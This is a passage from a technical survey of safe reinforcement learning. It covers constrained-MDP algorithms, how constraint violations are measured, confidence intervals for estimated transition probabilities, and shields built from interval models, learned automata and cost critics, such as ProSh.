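The agent may only use policies whose estimated cost is at most b, so their true cost is at most b as well. Among these policies, it picks the one with the highest optimistic reward, which leads it to try unfamiliar actions within the cost limit. As data accumulate, the allowances for uncertainty shrink and more policies qualify.

At the start, the allowances are so large that no policy passes. The agent therefore needs a baseline policy already known to be within budget, which it follows until the test becomes usable. Yu and colleagues say it is necessary to assume that the agent has such a policy. This is the same first-trial problem as before, with a trusted policy in place of Kosoy's trusted advisor. An earlier algorithm, AlwaysSafe, avoided the problem by using an abstraction of the transition model, which is also prior knowledge.

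The baseline has to be strictly under the budget because the agent uses the margin to explore. Suppose the budget is 1, the baseline costs 0.5 on average, and an episode can cost at most 10. The agent can then follow any policy whatsoever with probability 0.05 and the baseline otherwise, at an expected cost of no more than

0.95 · 0.5 + 0.05 · 10 = 0.975

This is within budget, although the agent acts without any restriction in one episode out of twenty. Throughout the theory, "zero violation in every episode" refers only to the policy's expected cost, not to what happens in the episode.

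Theorists measure the reward lost during learning by the regret, here the total shortfall over K episodes compared with the best policy that respects the budget. For DOPE+, it is at most of the order of

H^2.5 · S · √(A·K) / (b − baseline cost)

Halving the baseline's margin doubles the bound. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar guarantee for large state spaces described by a limited number of features. The agent runs the baseline only while its uncertainty about the baseline's cost exceeds half the margin. The number of such episodes grows only with the logarithm of K. After that, policies close to the baseline pass the test, and the agent can extend its exploration from there. It is an open question whether any algorithm can have a bound that doesn't divide by the margin.

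*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, October 2026) separates knowing a safe baseline policy from knowing what that policy costs. If the agent knows a strictly safe policy but not its cost, it can estimate the cost cautiously and still keep every episode within budget. If it knows neither, it first has to find a safe policy by trial and error. The total violation is then no longer zero, but it stays below a constant however long training continues. Li and colleagues suggest a slow rule-based controller as the baseline for a self-driving car. That is plausible, though someone still has to establish that the controller is safe on the roads in question.

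### Unsafe episodes hidden behind cautious ones

Not every paper that reports zero violation keeps each episode within budget. Write C_k for the expected cost of the policy used in episode k, and [x]₊ for x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two measures are in use:

- cancelling, or soft, violation: [Σ (C_k − b)]₊
- non-cancelling, or hard, violation: Σ [C_k − b]₊

*Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2024) gives a simple example of how violations can cancel across episodes. If an agent misses its target by 1 in every other episode and beats it by 1 in the rest, its net violation is zero even though half the episodes break the constraint.

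Algorithms that adjust a multiplier λ tend to produce this pattern. In the doorway problem, the best response is to push through every crowd when λ is below 1, at an expected cost of 0.5, and to turn back every time when λ is above 1, at a cost of 0. Neither response is the policy that costs 0.2, but an algorithm that keeps correcting λ can settle into pushing in 40% of episodes and turning back in 60%, which averages 0.2. Over 1,000 episodes, the cancelling violation is zero and the non-cancelling violation is 400 · 0.3 = 120. Yu and colleagues cite experiments in which such oscillation occurred.

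People at the doorway might not notice, because the optimal random policy would push equally often. The difference matters more when the unsafe episodes come in long blocks. An agent could push through every crowd for its first 400 trips, make up for it with 600 cautious ones, and have a cancelling violation of zero. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) describes the cancelling measure as the standard one for budgets and long-run averages. It suits a sensor that has to limit its average power consumption, since energy saved today offsets energy wasted yesterday, but it does not suit injuries, because later caution does not undo them.

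Even the non-cancelling measure lets costs within an episode offset each other. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the expected cost of every action. An action then counts as safe only if its cost is low enough and it can lead only to states that still have a safe action, much as in the winning region of a classical shield. The agent starts with neither the transition graph nor a safe policy. It treats each action as safe until it has evidence otherwise, so it breaks the limit while learning. The total excess is of the order of H·√(S·A·K). With 20 states (S), 4 actions (A) and 10 steps per episode (H), that is about 89,000 over a million episodes (K), or 10 million steps, ignoring constant factors. Zuo and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that never breaks the limit but assumes that the designer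 knows which transitions are possible and which part of the graph is safe to start in.

### Triple-Q and the cost of not storing a model

The algorithms of Liu and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues both estimate P. Until 2021, model-free algorithms with comparable guarantees needed a simulator, and for complex environments a perfect simulator is often as hard to build as a model. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, removed this requirement with an algorithm called Triple-Q. It keeps one Q-table for reward, one for cost, and a number Z, the "virtual queue", which estimates how far the agent has overspent so far. At each step, the agent picks the action with the best value of

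reward estimate − (Z/η) · cost estimate

where η is a constant, so Z/η acts as the multiplier λ. Every change in Z changes the problem that the Q-tables are supposed to solve, and they need time to catch up. Triple-Q therefore updates Z only once every K^0.6 episodes. In a million episodes, it makes about 250 updates, roughly 4,000 episodes apart.

This slows learning down. The regret of Triple-Q is of the order of

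H⁴ · √(S·A) · K^(4/5) / ζ

while model-based algorithms reach K^(1/2). At a million episodes, these powers are about 63,000 and 1,000. The gap widens with time: to cut the average loss per episode to a tenth, a model-based learner needs 100 times as many episodes and Triple-Q needs 100,000 times as many.

Triple-Q also guarantees zero violation, but only in the cancelling sense and only if K is large enough. For 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ζ = 0.5, the theorem requires more than 10⁵⁰ episodes. Worst-case proofs are often very loose, so the algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not cover any feasible training run.

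Zhou and colleagues reach a regret of H·√K with an algorithm called PRI, which stores no transition model. PRI relies on the fact that an optimal policy needs very few random choices. It first runs Triple-Q many times, with and without each action, to find out which actions it can discard. The remaining actions define a small set of deterministic policies, and PRI learns how often to use each one. It then combines them into a single policy, whereas Triple-Q only offers an average over all the policies it has used. The proof covers only problems that the paper calls well separated. The comparisons in the first stage are short, so they can go wrong when discarding a useful action makes very little difference to the reward.

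### Whether algorithms for linear MDPs close the gap

Other model-free algorithms reach √K without that restriction. They are designed for linear MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are a linear function of d known features of the state and action. An ordinary table is a special case with one feature for each state-action pair, so d = S·A. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff proved in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) that regret and cancelling violation are both at most of order √(d³H⁴K). On a table, this bound improves on Triple-Q's K^(4/5) but grows faster with the number of states.

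We can see which effect dominates by comparing when each bound becomes informative. Regret can never exceed K·H, the total reward available, so a bound above that gives no information. The table uses 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ζ = 0.5, and omits constants and logarithms. It includes OptDual-CMDP, a model-based algorithm from the comparison in Wei and colleagues.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Episodes before the bound means anything |
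|---|---|---|
| OptDual-CMDP | H²·√(S³AK) | 3.2 million |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2022, on a table | H²·√(S³A³K) | 51 million |
| Triple-Q | H⁴·√(SA)·K^(4/5)/ζ | 2 × 10²¹ |

By this measure, the algorithm for linear MDPs closes most of the gap. Whether it does so without estimating P is another matter. In every episode, it recomputes its Q-values by a least-squares fit to all the transitions it has ever recorded. On a table, the fit for a pair (s, a) is, apart from a small correction, the average of

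r(s, a) + V(s′)

over all recorded visits to that pair. In this average, each next state s′ counts in proportion to how often it has occurred. The result is therefore the Bellman equation with the observed frequencies in place of P, which is also what a model-based algorithm computes. The algorithm never writes the frequencies down, but it keeps the data they come from.

Ghosh and colleagues state that their algorithm needs space of the order of d²H + dAT, where T is the number of steps so far. Because its memory use grows with every step, it does not count as model-free under the usual storage convention. In the tabular setting, it matches the model-based rate in K by storing the equivalent of a model. PRI does save memory, storing H·S·A numbers instead of H·S²·A, but only for well-separated problems.

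Ghosh and colleagues' 2024 algorithm uses the same least-squares fit and extends the √K rate to non-cancelling violation. It needs no safe baseline and does not assume that a strictly safe policy exists. It searches for a suitable λ before each episode, in extremely small increments, instead of adjusting λ afterward. Kitamura and colleagues estimate that this takes K^H operations, or 10³⁰ for 1,000 episodes of 10 steps.

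Two papers from 2026 remove this obstacle. *Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm with a near-optimal rate for non-cancelling violation when a safety margin exists. Yu, Wei and Lee's *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (October 2026) achieves √K for both regret and non-cancelling violation without assuming a margin. The result holds even if an adversary changes the rewards and costs between episodes, provided that the agent sees them after each episode and the transition probabilities stay fixed. In May, *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (2026) had reached only K^(3/4) in a similar setting, or about 32,000 at a million episodes. Its algorithm keeps λ stable by mixing a little randomness into every policy, which makes the policies harder to evaluate from data. Yu, Wei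 and Lee stabilise λ without this mixing.

Neither algorithm keeps every episode within budget. The total violation, counted without letting under-budget episodes offset overruns, grows on the order of √K over K episodes, so the average overrun per episode shrinks towards zero. Ignoring constant factors, the average is about 0.001 after a million episodes. To keep the total at zero, the agent still needs a safe policy to start from.

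All these results rely on resets. For a single endless run, Aggarwal and colleagues report regret of order √T over T steps for model-based algorithms and T^(5/6) for the best tabular model-free algorithm. At a million steps, that is 1,000 against 100,000, ignoring constants. *Achieving Sub-Linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient algorithm that improves the model-free figure to (dT)^(3/4) for linear MDPs. The √T result assumes that every policy eventually visits every state, so no mistake is permanent. Aggarwal and colleagues also give a model-based rate of T^(2/3) under the weaker assumption that some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states the agent leaves for good. They knew of no model-free algorithm with a comparable guarantee. Even this weaker assumption rules out permanent mistakes such as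 a fatal fall.

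## Shields built from estimated transition probabilities

DOPE+ keeps its agent within budget by planning against a set of transition models that very probably includes the true P. A shield can also use such a set. The designer counts how often each action has led to each next state, puts a confidence interval around each estimated probability, and calculates the risk of a violation under the least favourable probabilities the intervals allow. The shield restricts the agent based on these worst-case risks. The designer doesn't need to know P, but someone has to collect the data before the shield is reliable.

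### From counts to intervals

Suppose a robot has taken an action N times and fallen k times, while the true probability of a fall is p. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed frequency is likely to be from p:

Pr( |k/N − p| ≥ c ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nc²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for c gives the half-width of an interval that contains p with probability at least 1 − δ:

c = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

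At the cliff edge, the robot falls with probability 0.002 on the long way, and the limit is 0.01. To certify the long way, the designer needs a confidence interval with a half-width of at most 0.008. With δ = 0.05, this takes about 28,800 trials, and on a real cliff the robot would fall about 58 times. If only one end of the interval matters, ln(1/δ) can replace ln(2/δ), as in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019), but the designer would still need about 23,400 trials, with about 47 falls.

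Hoeffding's half-width depends only on N and δ, so it must be wide enough for the least predictable case, an event with probability 0.5. A fall with probability 0.002 is far more predictable, and the Clopper-Pearson interval can be narrower for such events because its width also depends on k, the number of falls observed. Its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer falls in N trials would have probability δ/2, and its lower end is the value at which k or more falls would have probability δ/2. After 2 falls in 1,000 trials, the upper end is 0.0072, which is below the limit, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.045.

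A designer who plans 1,000 trials can therefore certify the long way if the robot falls at most three times. This happens about 86% of the time, and the expected number of falls drops from 58 to 2.

The saving is this large only because falls are rare. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) calculates how many samples guarantee an interval of a given width whatever the frequency. A frequency of one half requires the most samples, and in that case Hoeffding's inequality needs only about 1.3 times as many as Clopper-Pearson.

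A real environment has many transitions, and a single interval that does not contain the true probability can invalidate the shield. The usual remedy is to divide δ by the number of intervals. The required number of samples then grows slowly with the number of intervals, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. For example, a safety abstraction with 4,624 states and 4 actions has about 86 million possible transitions if any state might follow any other. Dividing an error probability of 0.05 among all of them increases the number of samples per action by a factor of about six under Hoeffding's inequality.

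Meggendorfer and colleagues reduce the number of intervals instead. An action with only two outcomes needs one interval, because the two probabilities add up to 1. An action needs none if its probabilities cannot affect the answer, for example because every outcome leads to success. With fewer and better intervals, they match the precision of the standard method using between 2 and 134 times fewer samples on nine benchmark problems. On a Pac-Man problem, they needed 99 samples, compared with 1,560 for the standard method.

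### Checking the intervals more than once

In the other 14% of cases at the cliff, the robot falls four or more times in its 1,000 trials. The designer will probably want to run more trials and recalculate the interval. But each 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong, so recalculating until the result looks good raises the chance that at least one interval is wrong. With ten calculations, that chance can be as high as 50%.

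Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for the usual kinds of interval, including Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson, there are transition probabilities for which an interval recalculated after every sample is certain to miss the true value at some point, provided δ is small enough. They find this mistake in most earlier work on estimating MDPs from samples, including the paper on ω-PAC. The objection may not apply to ω-PAC, because it sets the number of tries, k, in advance. If the estimate stays fixed after k tries, its chance of error counts only once.

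One remedy is to divide δ among the checks. If check i gets a share of 6/(π²i²), the shares never add up to more than 1, however many checks follow. With δ = 0.05, the first check at the cliff is allowed an error probability of about 0.030 and the second about 0.0076. The first check, at 1,000 trials, still passes with up to three falls. The second, at 2,000 trials, passes with up to eight, and a robot taking the long way passes it about 98% of the time.

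A confidence sequence gives an interval after every sample, with one guarantee for the whole sequence. It needs less data than separate checks because successive intervals share most of their samples and so tend to be right or wrong together. Because a shield needs only the average risk over the next states, the best method of Kueffner and colleagues also bounds this average directly instead of bounding each transition probability. On their benchmarks, it needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each problem. The 2019 method of Ashok and colleagues, the only earlier one that Kueffner and colleagues considered sound, needed 50 times as many.

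### The worst case within the intervals

An MDP with a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action is called a robust MDP. If the sets come from intervals, it is an interval MDP. One can picture an adversary who waits for the agent to choose an action and then picks the most harmful probabilities in the set. The least violation probability β that the agent can guarantee satisfies the equation for a known model with one addition, a maximum over the adversary's choices:

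β(s) = min over a of max over P in the set of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′)

In an interval MDP, the maximum is easy to find. Consider an action on the cliff path with three possible outcomes and some invented numbers:

| Next state | Interval for its probability | Risk β from there | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ground | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.916 |
| Loose ledge | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.080 |
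| Fall | 0.001 to 0.004 | 1 | 0.004 |

The calculation first assigns each outcome its lowest possible probability, which accounts for 0.921 of the total. It then assigns the remaining 0.079 to the most dangerous outcomes first, raising the fall to its maximum probability, then the ledge, and giving firm ground what is left. The worst-case risk is 0.0089. Assigning the remainder in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.0030.

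The adversary can make every estimate wrong in the harmful direction at once, and it can choose different probabilities each time the agent returns to the same state. In a real environment, P is fixed and the estimation errors partly cancel, so a shield built for the worst case usually blocks more than it has to.

### The robust shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine this worst case with the risk budget. As before, the agent has a budget q and names a budget q′(s′) for each possible next state, which must be at least β(s′). The condition on the average changes to

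average over the agent's choices of [ max over P in the set of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ] ≤ q

So the expected next budget must not exceed the current one, even if the adversary picks the probabilities. The induction that proves the known-model shield safe then works for every choice the adversary can make, including the true P if it lies in the set. In that case, the agent also respects the limit in the real environment. The statement that P lies in the set does not mention any policy, so one 95% confidence level applies to all policies throughout training and deployment.

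At the cliff, suppose the designer tests each route 1,000 times and sees 2 falls on the long way and 20 on the short way. The upper ends of the Clopper-Pearson intervals are 0.0072 and 0.0307. If x is the probability of taking the short way, the condition becomes

0.0307x + 0.0072(1 − x) ≤ 0.01

The robot is allowed to take the short way in about 12% of runs, compared with 44% when the designer knows P. With a reward of 10 for the short way and 5 for the other route, it earns 5.6 on average instead of 7.2. If each route is tested 20,000 times and falls occur at the expected rate, the share rises to about 38% and the average reward to 6.9. Those tests would include about 440 falls.

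The number of trials needed rises steeply when the safest policy's risk is close to the limit. Five crossings by the long way carry a total risk of 0.00996, which is just acceptable. To certify them, the designer has to show that the risk per crossing is at most 0.002008, when the true value is 0.002. Even with Clopper-Pearson intervals, this takes roughly 120 million trials.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also bound the reward that the shield gives up. Let η be the largest share of probability that any model in the set puts on the wrong next states, H the longest expected time until the outcome is settled, and ζ the margin by which the safest policy meets the requirement in the worst case. If the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, and the shield uses the exact worst-case β, the loss is at most

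2B · ηH / (ζ + ηH)

The bound goes to zero slowly as the intervals shrink. With η = 0.001, H = 20 and ζ = 0.05, it still allows a loss of 0.57B. The paper's general upper bound on H also grows exponentially with the number of states, so a designer without a tighter bound on H gets no useful bound on the loss. The safety theorem does not involve H.

### Outcomes that never occurred

Samples alone cannot rule out a transition. A designer who does not know the transition graph must therefore allow some probability for every unobserved transition, including those to unsafe states. The adversary can then add a small chance of an accident to every step, which makes an accident certain over unlimited time, so no shield exists, however large the sample.

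With a known graph, the designer sets the probabilities of impossible transitions to zero from the start. With a known p_min, the designer can do this after enough samples, using the rule that compares the lower ends of the intervals with 1 − p_min. For example, in a grid of 225 cells with five actions and an overall confidence of 95%, if an action always has the same outcome, the designer can rule out every other outcome after about 640 samples when p_min is 0.025, or about 16,000 when it is 0.001. Until then, the adversary can still use any unseen outcome.

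### Experiments with the robust shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on three environments, each in two variants:

- In media streaming, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty. It can fill the buffer slowly or fast, but it may use the fast option at most 50 times in 100 steps. In the second variant, the fast option instead tends to raise a danger level that has to stay below a maximum.
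- In a 15-by-15 grid world, the agent collects rewards in coloured regions while 10% of its moves go astray. It has to avoid bombs with probability at least 0.5. In the second variant it may touch a bomb, but must then reach a medic within ten steps and stay for one more step, with probability at least 0.99.
- In Pac-Man, the player collects coins and avoids one ghost, with an allowed risk of 0.05. In the second variant the player's own moves also go astray, and the allowed risk is 0.5. The safety abstraction leaves out the coins, which reduces the game to 4,624 states.

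The experiments compared four shields, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. One shield used the true probabilities, and another treated the observed frequencies as exact. The other two were robust shields, one built knowing the graph and the other knowing only p_min.

With few samples, it was sometimes impossible to build a robust shield. In the second Pac-Man variant, the intervals were so wide that the worst-case risk at the start already exceeded the limit. Once a robust shield existed, the agent met its safety requirement, at first by a wide margin and with a low reward. With more samples, its reward came close to that of the agent whose shield used the true probabilities. The agent whose shield treated frequencies as exact often violated the requirement.

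These results agree with the theorem but add little evidence for it. Each safety measurement used 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three training runs. A policy that violates its requirement in 5% of episodes completes 15 episodes without a violation 46% of the time, so such a test cannot establish a safety level of 99%. The evidence against the shield based on frequencies is stronger, because frequent failures show up even in a small test.

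The implementation also gives the agent less freedom than the theory does. The agent picks two actions and a probability for mixing them, and the program divides any spare budget evenly, adding the same amount to β in every next state. The theorem about reward assumes that the agent can instead save its budget for the places where risk yields the most reward, which might increase its total reward.

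The data came from a simulator that could start in any state. The simulator only needs to model the safety abstraction, which for Pac-Man would be how the player and the ghost move. On the grid, taking 20,000 samples for each of five actions in each of 225 cells requires 22.5 million simulated moves, many of them next to bombs. A real robot could not collect the data this way.

### Learning the shield while acting

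Learning from a log of past decisions avoids the accidents that collecting new data could cause. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build an interval MDP from a fixed data set and compute a worst-case shield from it. Their agent can't collect more data, so the intervals on transition probabilities stay wide for actions that rarely appear in the log.

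Brorholt and colleagues turn this construction into a loop for an agent that has to gather its own data, starting each episode from the same initial state. The designer supplies the transition graph. The loop then works as follows:

1. From all transitions recorded so far, the program estimates an interval for each transition probability.
2. A model checker computes, for every state and action, the worst-case probability of a violation within the next 100 steps, assuming the safest possible behaviour after that action.
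3. The new shield allows every action for which this probability is at most 5%.
4. The agent trains under the shield for 1,000 episodes, records what happens, and the program returns to step 1.

If no action meets the 5% threshold, the shield allows the safest action and any other within one percentage point of it. This fallback rule ensures that the agent can always act, but it sets no limit on the risk. Before the first episode there are no data and nearly every action looks unsafe, so the agent trains mostly under the fallback rule in the early episodes.

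This is much weaker protection than a risk budget, because the shield does not track past risk. The default method for estimating the intervals also has no statistical guarantee. It starts from a prior interval and shifts the ends as counts arrive, which narrows the intervals faster than Hoeffding's inequality does. The program can use Hoeffding intervals instead, with an error probability of 10% for each estimate of the model. But a run of 10,000 episodes includes nine estimates based on data, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 90%. A confidence sequence would fix this part of the argument.

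### Risky actions and unexplored actions

A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less cautious. Suppose the agent has tried one action 1,000 times, with 100 accidents, and has never tried another. The interval for the first action's risk runs from 0.08 to 0.12, and for the second from 0 to 1. A shield that blocks any action whose worst-case risk exceeds 0.05 will block both. It is right to block the first, but the second may be safe, and the agent can't collect the data to narrow its interval while the shield blocks it.

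The lower ends of the intervals do differ between the two cases, so an optimistic shield, which uses the best case instead of the worst, blocks the first action and allows the second. The agent then learns about the second action by trying it, which causes real accidents if the action is dangerous.

A point estimate can have the same problem as a cautious interval. One of the estimators that Brorholt and colleagues tested starts by assuming that all possible outcomes are equally likely, and gives this assumption the weight of several observations. With their settings, if an action has two possible outcomes and one is an accident, the estimated risk is 50% before the first try and still 7.6% after 100 tries without an accident. In an environment where an ant has to get past a predator, agents with this estimator almost never left the area around the start.

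To keep the agent exploring, Brorholt and colleagues have it pick a random action with probability 0.05 at each step, choosing from all actions, including those the shield blocks. When they limited the random choices to allowed actions, the agent tended to stop exploring as soon as the shield had approved one route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in two others the agent missed much better ones.

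No safety guarantee can hold during training, because the agent sometimes chooses actions at random without the shield. It makes about five such choices in a 100-step episode, and the chance that it makes none is 0.6%. In a state where one of four actions is fatal, an unshielded random choice has a 25% chance of killing the agent, however good the shield has become.

### Results over 100 runs

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations on five environments and repeated each run 100 times. For comparison, they trained agents without a shield and agents with an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle shield.

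The oracle and adaptive shields differ in reward. In the gravity environment, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, and later checkpoints are riskier. Without a shield, the final policy earned 30.4 but was unsafe in 99% of episodes. With the oracle shield, it earned 19.9 and was unsafe in 4.5%. With the adaptive shield, it was about as safe, at 4.0%, but earned only 8.3, so not knowing the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half.

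Caution did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold, and the shield had used its fallback rule most of the time. The agent had found an imperfect route early on and flew it often, so the intervals there became narrow and the route looked safer than alternatives with little data. The shield then kept the agent on that route, even though a less familiar one might have been safer. An optimistic shield allowed more exploration.

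The look-ahead, the number of steps over which the shield calculates the risk, had a large effect. The table gives the final policy's average reward and the probability of an unsafe episode. In crossroads, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding one where the risk comes late, then follows that road for 100 steps.

| Look-ahead in steps | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
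|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In crossroads, the shield gave no protection with a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, because the danger was further away than that when the agent had to choose. In gravity, each increase in look-ahead made the policy safer but less rewarding. In aircraft, where episodes end after 20 steps, increasing the look-ahead beyond 25 changed nothing. A designer who doesn't know how late the risks come has no obvious way to choose the look-ahead. It is safer to err toward a long one, but that also gives the adversary more steps over which to accumulate estimation errors.

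More frequent updates did not reliably help either. When the program updated the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the reward in the predator environment fell from 5.3 to −10.7, and the share of unsafe episodes rose from 4.5% to 9.7%. Unsafe episodes also rose in the aircraft task. In the gravity task, the violations disappeared, but so did the reward. After every update, the agent has to adapt its policy to a different set of available actions.

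### Shields from learned automata

The adaptive shield still needs the transition graph. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) avoid needing the graph by learning the safety model's states as well as its probabilities. Their agent records each episode as a sequence of actions and safety-relevant observations. A program arranges these sequences in a tree, where episodes share a branch until they differ. It then merges two nodes whenever a statistical test finds no significant difference between what followed them. The program uses the resulting small MDP to compute a shield that looks two steps ahead. It repeats the procedure with all the data after every 1,000 episodes.

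Merging lets experience carry over from one place to another. In the grid worlds, an observation consists of the terrain type and the directions of any neighbouring pits. If the agent has slipped into a pit from one icy tile, the learned model can predict the danger on similar tiles that the agent has never visited. The observations also contain substantial prior knowledge, since the designer has decided what is relevant to safety and the agent can detect adjacent pits.

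Tappler and colleagues use two rules for unexplored actions. During training, they model an action with no data as leaving the agent where it is, so the shield permits it. For the final shield, they model such an action as leading to a violation, so the shield blocks it. The first rule avoids the standstill that a cautious shield can cause, but the agent then learns about each kind of danger by running into it. They acknowledge that the agent "needs to experience some safety violations" and that the method cannot enforce absolute safety. The final shield also comes with no stated confidence, because the probabilities in the learned model are point estimates and the merging procedure finds the correct model only in the limit of unlimited data.

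The experiments covered 24 slippery grid worlds, with three layouts in eight sizes, and each was repeated 30 times. In the layout where the route zigzags between pits, shielding made no difference on the three smallest grids. On the fourth, agents with a shield reached a positive average return after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 15,000 without one. On the two largest, the unshielded agents still did not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. The layout with walls gave similar results, and the benefit there was greatest where the learned model was much smaller than the grid, so that the agent learned about many tiles from each fall. In the third layout, where the pits lay farther from the best routes, the shield had hardly any effect.

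*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) also learns an automaton from the agent's experience, but Tappler and colleagues point out that it assumes a deterministic environment. Observing a transition once is therefore enough to know its outcome, so the learner doesn't have to estimate probabilities. Waga and colleagues adjusted both the learning algorithm and the shield so that a lack of prior knowledge doesn't block necessary exploration. In their experiments, the method significantly reduced the number of unwanted events during training but did not eliminate them.

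## Shields built from a learned cost estimate, with no model

Counting transitions and learning automata both depend on the agent seeing the same situation repeatedly. A robot with continuous joint angles and speeds almost never sees the same situation twice. It can instead learn the expected future cost of each action from experience, without a model. The learned function, usually a neural network, is called a cost critic, and a shield can use its estimates to decide which actions to allow.

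### Learning future cost without P

Write Q*(s, a) for the least expected future cost after action a in state s, discounted by γ. With a known transition model, it follows from a Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q*(s′, a′)

A cost critic Q approximates Q* with the same kind of update as Q-learning, using the cost c in place of the reward and a minimum in place of the maximum:

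Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ c + γ · min Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

This is a temporal-difference update because it corrects each estimate using its difference from an estimate made one step later. A backup policy then chooses the action with the lowest estimate in every state. This policy is the safest behaviour the agent has found so far.

The simplest shield compares each cost estimate with a threshold. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) does this in an algorithm called SQRL, whose critic estimates the probability of failure. Its safety proof assumes that the critic is accurate after pre-training and that every transition into failure has at least some minimum probability. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared SQRL's critic with the correct answer on a simple system. The critic identified most of the safe states, but the result depended heavily on the threshold.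 SQRL also used a discount factor of 0.7, so a crash certain to happen ten steps later counts as a failure probability of about 0.03. Another method, Conservative Safety Critics, deliberately overestimates risk, but only on average, so it can still underestimate the risk in a particular state.

A threshold on each action also ignores the risk the agent has already taken. Lyapunov methods limit the total instead. They give each state s an allowance L(s) for future cost, and accept a policy if, averaged over its actions,

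c(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · L(s′) ≤ L(s)

in every state, and the allowance at the start is within the budget. Applying the inequality step after step shows that the policy's expected cost is within the budget too. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) constructs L by linear programming and proves that its method always returns a policy within budget. For unknown environments, it offers versions that learn their values from data. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends the approach to continuous actions, such as motor torques. As Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, point out, the guarantees then depend on accurate critics, on linear approximations around the current policy, and on a well-behaved baseline policy.

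### How ProSh restricts the agent

Their own algorithm, ProSh, combines a cost critic with the risk budget used in shields for known models. Without P, the shield can't average the budgets of the possible next states, so in ProSh the agent assigns a budget to each action instead. In state s with remaining budget x, one step works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a probability and a budget y(a) for each action.
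2. The shield raises any y(a) that is below the critic's estimate Q(s, a) to that estimate.
3. The shield averages these budgets, weighted by the proposed probabilities. If the average is at most x, the proposal stands.
4. Otherwise, the shield moves probability from the proposed actions to the backup action, the one with the lowest estimated cost, until the average equals x.
5. If the estimated cost of the backup action is itself above x, the agent takes the backup action and assigns it the whole budget.

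The agent then arrives in some state s′. Its new budget is the estimated least cost from there, plus any part of y(a) that was more than the action needed:

x′ = min Q(s′, a′) + (y(a) − Q(s, a)) / γ

The delivery robot at the crowded doorway, with its budget of 0.2 per trip, shows the effect. Suppose the critic is exact and there is no discounting. The robot takes the hall, where it meets a crowd half the time. The hall has an estimated cost of 0 because the robot can always turn back, so the robot reaches the doorway with its full budget. If there is a crowd and the robot proposes to push, the cost of 1 exceeds that budget. The shield therefore makes the robot turn back with probability 0.8, and raises the budget to 1 if it pushes.

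The robot therefore pushes through 20% of the crowds it meets, and its expected cost per trip is 0.1, half the budget. The best policy pushes through 40% and earns an average reward of 1.2, compared with 1.1 under ProSh. ProSh leaves half the budget unused because the robot has the same 0.2 at a clear doorway, where it doesn't need any. With a known P, the agent could assign 0.4 to the crowded doorway and nothing to the clear one.

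Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove optimality only for deterministic environments, where each action has one possible next state and the budget doesn't need to be divided. They show that if the starting budget is slightly larger, by an amount that depends on the critic's error, some shielded policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the original budget. For random environments, they suggest learning a function that divides the budget among the next states.

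### The safety bound

The safety theorem covers random environments as well. Let Δ be the critic's largest error, meaning the largest difference between Q(s, a) and Q*(s, a) over all states and actions. If the starting budget x₀ is at least the estimated least cost from the start, any policy that obeys the shield has an expected discounted cost of at most

x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

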